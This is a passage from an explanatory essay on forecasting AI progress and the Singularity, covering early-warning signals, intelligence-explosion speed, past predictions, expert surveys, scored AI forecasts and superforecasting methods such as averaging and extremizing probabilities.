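Researchers often test warning signals on past collapses, which can make the signals look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated animal populations in an environment that never changed, so no tipping point was approaching, but 266 populations died out by chance. Many of these showed rising variance and autocorrelation before they collapsed, a pattern that was much less common in populations in general.

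A population usually dies out by chance only after several bad years in quick succession. Those years look like slow recovery, even though the population would probably have bounced back if better years had followed. Anyone who studied only the populations that collapsed would conclude that the warning signals work. Researchers also need to study the populations that survived to find out how often the signals are false alarms. Likewise, someone who looks for signs of the Singularity in the years before the Industrial Revolution should check how often the same signs appeared when no revolution followed.

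Ashwin and colleagues show that extrapolation can fail even when the measurements are good. In one of their simulations, conditions worsen until they nearly reach the threshold and then improve. A forecaster who extends the trend shortly before conditions improve will wrongly predict a collapse.

They also studied pairs of systems in which a slow one drives a faster one. The slow system hardly changes for a long time, so the fast one shows no warning signs. Once the slow system starts to tip, it can push the fast one past its threshold before finishing its own transition. The warning for the fast system then lasts only about as long as the slow system takes to tip, no matter how many years of data the forecaster has.

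Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds that critical slowing down is a reliable warning sign only when conditions change slowly compared with how fast the system responds. Greenhouse gases are building up faster than the deep ocean can respond, so the ocean lags behind the state it would eventually settle into. Some systems tip under rapid change but would have survived the same change if it had happened slowly. Forecasters also cannot check their methods against earlier cases of man-made climate tipping, because there have been none.

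A warning can be tested only if it includes a deadline. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends predicting whether a system will tip within a fixed period, and counting both missed events and false alarms. How sensitive the warning should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a precaution has no drawbacks, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If it has serious drawbacks, repeated false alarms may lead them to ignore a later, correct warning.

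### How fast an intelligence explosion could be

Vinge expected the Singularity to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and suggested that the human era might be over "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began. He reasoned that evolution works by slow trial and error in the world, people can quickly simulate many ideas in their heads, and more intelligent machines could simulate far more. In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the final stage could take a fraction of a second.

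In the same discussion, Hanson argued that faster thinking need not mean faster growth. If calculations become quicker, everything that depends on them becomes cheaper, and the economy jumps once and then grows at its old rate unless something else raises it. He also pointed out that average intelligence test scores had risen steadily for decades without accelerating, even though people who think better should also be better at finding ways to improve thinking.

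Max More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to anything much more intelligent. He noted that people already have human-level intelligence and have not worked out how to increase it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers can copy an AI system, alter it and test the result, which they can't do with a brain. His stronger argument is that even a very intelligent machine must wait for experiments and for other people. He observed that businesses used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

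Waiting for experiments limits how much AI can speed up research. If half of a project's time is spent on experiments that AI cannot speed up, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, which makes research only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would only be twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if the experiments take up no more than a tenth of the original time. AI could reduce the time spent on experiments by choosing better ones and avoiding unnecessary ones, so the limit isn't fixed.

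AI already speeds up its own development. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a year's progress would take six months, or between four and nine months across METR's range. This is far slower than Vinge's runaway, but it would still halve the time people have to notice and respond to a given amount of progress.

METR's estimate measures how much AI helps research now, so it cannot show whether a runaway is close. That depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement lets AI find a further improvement of r per cent, which leads to another of r² per cent, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) per cent, which is 2 per cent when r is 0.5 and 10 per cent when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the improvements do not shrink and the total grows without limit. An estimate for r of 0.9, give or take 0.15, would cover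 both a total of 4 per cent and a runaway.

### What could give warning

Critical slowing down is unlikely to help forecasters anticipate an intelligence explosion, because the theory assumes a system that keeps returning to a stable state, whereas AI keeps improving. Forecasters have no reason to expect test scores to fluctuate more before the explosion, so they have to watch quantities connected with its causes or effects instead.

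| Indicator | How often people measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon | Several times a year, as companies release models | Misses models that companies keep to themselves |
| Speed of research inside AI companies | Occasionally, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic | Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence |
| Sales of AI chips | Every three months | Misses progress from better algorithms |
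| Output of the American economy | Every three months, with a first estimate about a month later | Rises only after businesses have put AI to use |
| Output of the world economy | Usually once a year | Arrives too late to show a rapid change |

The speed of research inside companies would be the most direct sign of an intelligence explosion, since one would begin there. It is also among the hardest signs for outsiders to measure. Economic output is much easier to measure, but under Vinge's timetable the whole change could happen between two quarterly figures. If More is right and the change takes years or decades, ordinary statistics would show it in time for people to respond.

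Vinge listed some earlier symptoms, such as machines taking over more and more skilled jobs and new ideas spreading faster. He also named a sign that the Singularity was not coming, which was hardware improvements leveling off because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. These signs could help show which way events are heading, but they would not distinguish a Singularity two years away from one twenty years away.

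Forecasters might not detect an acceleration in the task time horizon until most of the remaining time had passed. Suppose that its next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, so that all of them fit into 18 months. After nine months, the horizon would be only about 1.5 times as long as if it had doubled steadily every 3.6 months. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two, and the gap would not reach that size until about ten and a half months had passed, leaving seven and a half. Combining results from several models would reveal the difference sooner, if companies released enough of them in that time.

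Vinge thought the event that set off the Singularity would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were only adjusting a few settings. If so, the task time horizon of released models might look normal beforehand, and the first warning would have to come from inside the researchers' company.

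## Forecasts of advanced AI checked against events

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was too early, but recent forecasts of how well AI would do on particular tests were mostly too low. Anyone correcting a forecast of the Singularity for past mistakes has to decide which of these two track records applies.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The table scores the best-known dates as of December 2026.

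| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, by 2000 | 1965 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | Failed in 2023 |
| Vinge: a surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | 1993 | Right about 2005, open until the end of 2030 |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 1999 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Open |

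In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950, expected machines to fool judges about 30 per cent of the time by 2000. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that after five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The date given by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, refers to a harder test. The rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor set each interview at two hours.

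Kurzweil also made many shorter-range predictions, including a large set for 2009. In 2010 he counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, asked volunteers to assess his record and found it surprisingly good, though his own assessment was very inaccurate. Luu, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, recalls reviewing futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding them, including Kurzweil's, generally wrong in both results and reasoning. Many such predictions are vague, so the verdict depends a good deal on who is judging.

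### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked at a much larger set of predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 of them, dating back to the 1950s, and 95 included a date for when machines would match human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

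The predicted dates varied enormously, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was a date 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 that they classed as non-expert. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had made no visible difference. They had expected this because people learn to judge well mainly from quick feedback, which nobody predicting human-level AI gets.

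In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts discovered that the comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. The published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible entries. That entry seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained hunch or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions were labeled this way. Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared among both the experts and the non-experts, because the data included several predictions from each of them. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

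Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. This does not show that the specialists know more, because people who think general AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it. Their early dates may have led them into the field rather than resulted from their expertise. Grace's discovery removed the evidence that experts do no better than others, but it did not show that they do better.

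After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely and, except among the "others", still tend to put AI about two decades away. They also still resemble failed predictions, but that was never strong evidence, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed. The failed predictions were therefore bound to be mostly short-range ones. A prediction made in 1980 that AI was sixty years away, for example, could not have been among them.

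### Living to see it

A popular explanation for the dates people choose is that they hope to be alive for the event. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each predicted date fell close to that colleague's seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later called this pattern the Maes–Garreau law.

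Armstrong and Sotala tested it on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that death, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range, so the excess is about three predictions. This test did not use the misread column.

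It does not rule out a looser version of the suspicion, that most people pick some date within their lifetimes. But a habit of saying "in about twenty years" would have the same effect, since a forty-year-old who says this will nearly always be naming a date they can expect to see, whether or not they hope to benefit.

### What surveys of researchers found

Armstrong and Sotala's collection covers only people who chose to publish a date, whereas surveys also reach researchers who would not have volunteered one. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 people who answered, in 2012 and 2013, gave a median date between 2040 and 2050 for a 50% chance, and 2075 for a 90% chance.

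AI Impacts has run the largest surveys since then, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey year | Researchers who answered | Median date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The forecast date barely moved in the six years between the first two rounds of the AI Impacts survey. In the next fourteen months it moved 13 years closer, which cut the expected wait from 38 years to 24. ChatGPT came out during those fourteen months. AI Impacts also widened its sample, drawing from six leading conferences and journals in 2023, compared with two in 2022.

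These dates also depend heavily on wording. Some researchers in the 2023 survey were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and their median date was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date given for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, although such machines could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about AI are more likely to work in the field.

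The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then merge the curves. Suppose two of five researchers are certain that AI will arrive in 2040 and three are certain that it never will. The median answer is then "never", but the average of the five gives a 40 per cent chance by 2040.

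The newest large panel to give dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The institute asked them when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

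The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it arriving by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The often-quoted date of 2050 therefore leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held all these median views would put the overall probability at 40 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by around 2057. The superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

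Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The median date on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Metaculus uses a different definition of AGI. Its median was about 50 years away in 2020, although the date moved two years later in the year before February 2026.

A single median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent or more, and another quarter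 gave 30 per cent or less.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related technology, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025.

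Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

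If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, these averages give Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the specialists. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 per cent.

Four bad misses are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because all four events depended on the same advances in language models. A forecaster who was wrong about those advances would naturally be wrong about all four. The superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four events at about 1 in 32,000 only if the events were independent.

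The forecasters in the tournament also expected too much of some technologies. The median superforecaster predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

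Across all 38 questions, specialists in the relevant field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group, taken individually, beat simply extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend.

### Grading AI 2027

Scenarios are usually hard to score because they describe one possible future in loose terms. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) includes many numbers so that readers can check it. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so a 2027 without AGI would not by itself refute their forecast.

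In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with events. They calculated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario for each quantitative prediction, and judged the overall pace to be about 65 per cent of the scenario's. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Most of the events the scenario described were on schedule.

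At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, events would take proportionally longer. The scenario's final year, 2027, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the events of that year would run from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029.

Accuracy varied widely from one prediction to another. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached about $20 billion. The scenario also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5. The forecasters had made a mistake in a published graph of METR's task time horizon. Progress almost exactly matched the curve they had meant to draw, but was only two-thirds as fast as the curve they published.

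They changed their view sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

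Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. That would be five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February the same measure had been behind it. Less than three months before the update, even the boldest version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

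All of the update's authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median date of February 2027.

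The February date deserves less weight than the others. The remaining runs had been very unlikely under the model, so they may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The revision also relies heavily on a single estimate made at one company and on a guess about its cause. But the forecast is specific enough to check at the end of 2027.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

The widest recent comparison of forecasters is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which reviews the previous 18 months. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

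Todd, a writer on AI who had expected fast progress, also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. Models passed the first figure a year early, scoring 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
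|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task time horizon at 80 per cent success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

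The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one such problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, because he expected a wider gap between problems with known answers and problems that call for new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

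Todd traces his mistakes to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and by early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains in low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, but he tended to expect the next gain to be about two points again.

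OpenAI's widely reported revenue figure of $70 billion for September was later corrected to about $50 billion. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue for that month at around $65 billion, which brings the total for the two companies to about $115 billion, still well above the $90 billion that the superforecasters expected by December. The companies count sales through partners differently, but the total would exceed the forecast unless Anthropic's revenue was below $40 billion by OpenAI's method. The correction may affect the claim that the total had reached $100 billion by July.

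*AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion in September 2026. That was too low whether OpenAI's original or corrected figure is used, and Anthropic was earning more than the corrected figure. But the correction makes one of Todd's own forecasts look worse. He had expected leading AI companies to be earning $225 billion by the end of the year. The two companies' combined revenue would have to nearly double from the corrected September figure of $115 billion to reach that, rather than grow by two-thirds from the original $135 billion. Todd still counted the forecast as within his range of uncertainty.

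AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five bold public predictions by September 2026 and judged four of them wrong, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would soon make radiologists obsolete. The site chooses the loudest claims, so it mostly tests people who expected a lot from AI. Prominent sceptics have made mistakes too. Luu notes that the AI critic Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent the following year.

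### A shared bias towards slow progress

Individual forecasters make mistakes in different directions, and averaging their forecasts cancels much of this random error. It cannot remove an error that they all share. Suppose each of n forecasters misses by a shared amount b plus a personal amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average forecast is

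b² + σ²/n.

If forecasters share an error of 30 points and each has a separate error of 20, one forecaster typically misses by 36 points, and the average of a hundred forecasters still misses by about 30.

The recent AI forecasts fit this pattern. Superforecasters, specialists and the public mostly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The disappointing results for hydrogen and carbon capture suggest that the bias was specific to AI. The misses overlap in time and share a cause, so dozens of them may amount to little more than the single mistake of expecting the faster progress since 2024 to fade.

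This bias is hard to correct for because it isn't constant, and some forecasts of the same period predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention a survey whose respondents predicted a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the best model reached 81. Moving every forecast forward to allow for past caution would have made that error larger. The bias may also shrink as people learn about it. Todd says that his forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025, but the panel's forecasts from spring 2026 were soon out of date. The median expert expected AI's task time horizon at 80 per cent success to reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

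### From test scores to the Singularity

The record does not justify applying the same correction to dates for AGI or the Singularity. Progress on tests was much faster than forecasters expected. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent in about five years, and they came close to that in just over one. If experts' forecasts for AGI were too slow by a similar factor, their median date of 2050 would move to about 2031. But the forecasts of how much people would use AI at work were only slightly too low, and Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

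The failed forecasts by Good and others do not justify moving the dates later, either. Until human-level AI exists, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong, so a list of failed forecasts would contain only early ones even if most forecasters had chosen dates that were too late.

It is also unclear whether people who forecast test scores well are better at forecasting the long run. The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with the chances they gave to various catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The next large group of tournament questions is due to be settled in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. In 2022 the specialists gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.

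## How to get better probabilities

Training forecasters, having them work in teams and carefully averaging their forecasts all improve accuracy, and the best forecasters tend to stay ahead from year to year. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from questions about the next few months. The little evidence that covers decades is about slow-moving subjects such as national borders, which have a long record of comparable cases that the Singularity lacks.

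### Tetlock's twenty-year study

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking professional commentators on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 of them. They judged, for example, whether a leader would stay in power or an economy would grow faster over the next few years, both in countries they specialised in and in others.

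Tetlock found that specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than experts from other fields, and that they had trouble beating a rule that gave each outcome its base rate. Experts' style of thinking mattered more than their specialty. "Foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects some reviewers' claim that the book proved experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy did fall as the questions reached further ahead, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the subject. But the main study stopped at five years, so it could not show that longer forecasts were hopeless.

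### Training, teams and selection

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament for five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

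The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, with or without training in probability. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for base rates, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers named the top 2 per cent, 60 people, superforecasters and put them in five teams of their own. The researchers asked 199 questions over the two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. A question stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts until it closed.

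The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so someone who always says 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5 here instead of 0.25.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
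| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle period, training alone reduced the score by 8 per cent, teamwork alone by 18 per cent and the two together by 28 per cent. Superforecasters scored 32 per cent lower than the trained teams. They were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last, so their skill improved accuracy at least as much as several weeks of news did.

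Because the researchers assigned training and teamwork at random, we can be fairly confident that these caused the improvement. The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, since they had better teammates and also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Luck cannot account for their lead, because people who reach the top by luck fall back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row.

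*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined 743 of the participants and found that accuracy correlated with intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that intelligence was only one of several factors, and that the best forecasters also spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts.

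Good methods can still produce a bad score on any one question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near the base rate, about 20 per cent, and went lower as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Lowering the probability as time ran out was still sensible, and doing so improves scores over many questions.

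### Combining several forecasts

Averaging cancels random errors, though not the errors that forecasters share. There are several ways to average probabilities, and one of the best uses odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For three forecasts of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(1.5 × 2.33 × 4)^(1/3) = 14^(1/3) = 2.41.

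Turning this back into a probability gives 2.41/3.41, or about 71 per cent. The ordinary average is 70 per cent, so the choice of method hardly matters here, but it matters much more when someone is nearly certain. If one person says 1 per cent and another says 50, the ordinary average is 25.5 per cent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 9 per cent. The second method gives a confident forecaster more influence, which helps if the confidence rests on good evidence and hurts otherwise.

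The Good Judgment Project's best formula gave forecasters different weights and discounted older forecasts. It also "extremized" the result, or moved it closer to 0 or 100 per cent. A simple way to do this is to raise the combined odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, odds of 2.41 (71 per cent) become 3.74 (79 per cent).

A group can be right to be surer than its average member when its members have different evidence. Suppose that the three forecasters all started at even odds, and each then saw a different and independent piece of evidence. Multiplying their odds combines the evidence and gives 14 to 1, or 93 per cent. This is the same as raising the geometric mean of their odds to the power 3, the number of forecasters. Each was right to be cautious with only a third of the evidence, but anyone who has all of it should be more confident. If they all saw the same evidence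 and differ only because of random errors in judging it, each already has all the evidence, and 71 per cent is the better answer. A power of 1.5 suits a group whose information partly overlaps.

When people all have the same information, sharpening makes the forecast overconfident. Suppose everyone says 70 per cent after reading the same report, and 70 per cent is correct. A power of 1.5 gives 78 per cent, which does little harm. A power of 3 gives 93 per cent and raises the expected Brier score (on the usual scale from 0 to 1) from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50 per cent.

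The right adjustment also depends on the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10 per cent, and three people with independent evidence each say 20 per cent. Each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, so together they raise the odds from 1/9 to 1.27, which is a probability of 56 per cent. The simple formula, which raises the odds to a power of 1.5, would instead lower the forecast from 20 to 11 per cent, because it always moves forecasts away from 50 per cent. Forecasts of rare events should therefore be moved away from the base rate instead, which requires knowing the base rate.

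Tetlock and colleagues compared ordinary averaging with a more complex method that takes the base rate into account in this way. With enough forecasters, the complex method was more accurate for events 5 and 10 years ahead, but the ordinary average did slightly better at 25 years. They suggest that forecasters have different specialist knowledge about the next decade, but that their 25-year forecasts differ mostly because of random error. Averaging itself helped most at 25 years.

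Someone with a long record of settled questions can calculate how much sharpening would have worked best on those questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting website Metaculus, found that a similar correction lowered AI systems' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But nobody has such a record for forecasts of dates decades away. People who forecast advanced AI also read many of the same graphs and reports, so a plain average of their forecasts is probably safer than a sharpened one.

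### How skill falls with the horizon

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked forecasters a few longer-range questions. They gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' scores with those of a rule that always gave the base rate as its probability. The comparison unfairly favored the rule, because the researchers calculated the base rate from what later happened.

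| Brier score (scale from 0 to 1) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists cut the base-rate rule's error by about two-thirds in forecasts 10 years ahead and by half at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9 per cent to those that did not. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists. Both groups cut the error by about a third at 10 years but by only about an eighth at 25. Tetlock and colleagues think the difference between the two topics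 may arise because the engineering behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a secession.

Some skill can therefore last for decades, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The good scores on nuclear weapons depend on just India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues had chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance, and they describe the period as placid.

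They also checked whether people's forecasts for different periods fitted together. If an event has a constant chance f of happening in each period, its chance of happening within T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If an event has a constant 10 per cent chance of happening every five years, the chance that it happens within 10 years is 19 per cent, and within 25 years 41 per cent. People who started at 10 per cent or more usually raised their forecasts for later dates too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the results of this calculation. The chance of a Singularity is unlikely to stay constant, but the calculation is still a useful check. Someone who gives it 10 per cent in the next five years and 15 per cent in the next 25 must believe that if it hasn't happened in the first five years, it will become much less likely.

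### Base rates and events without precedent

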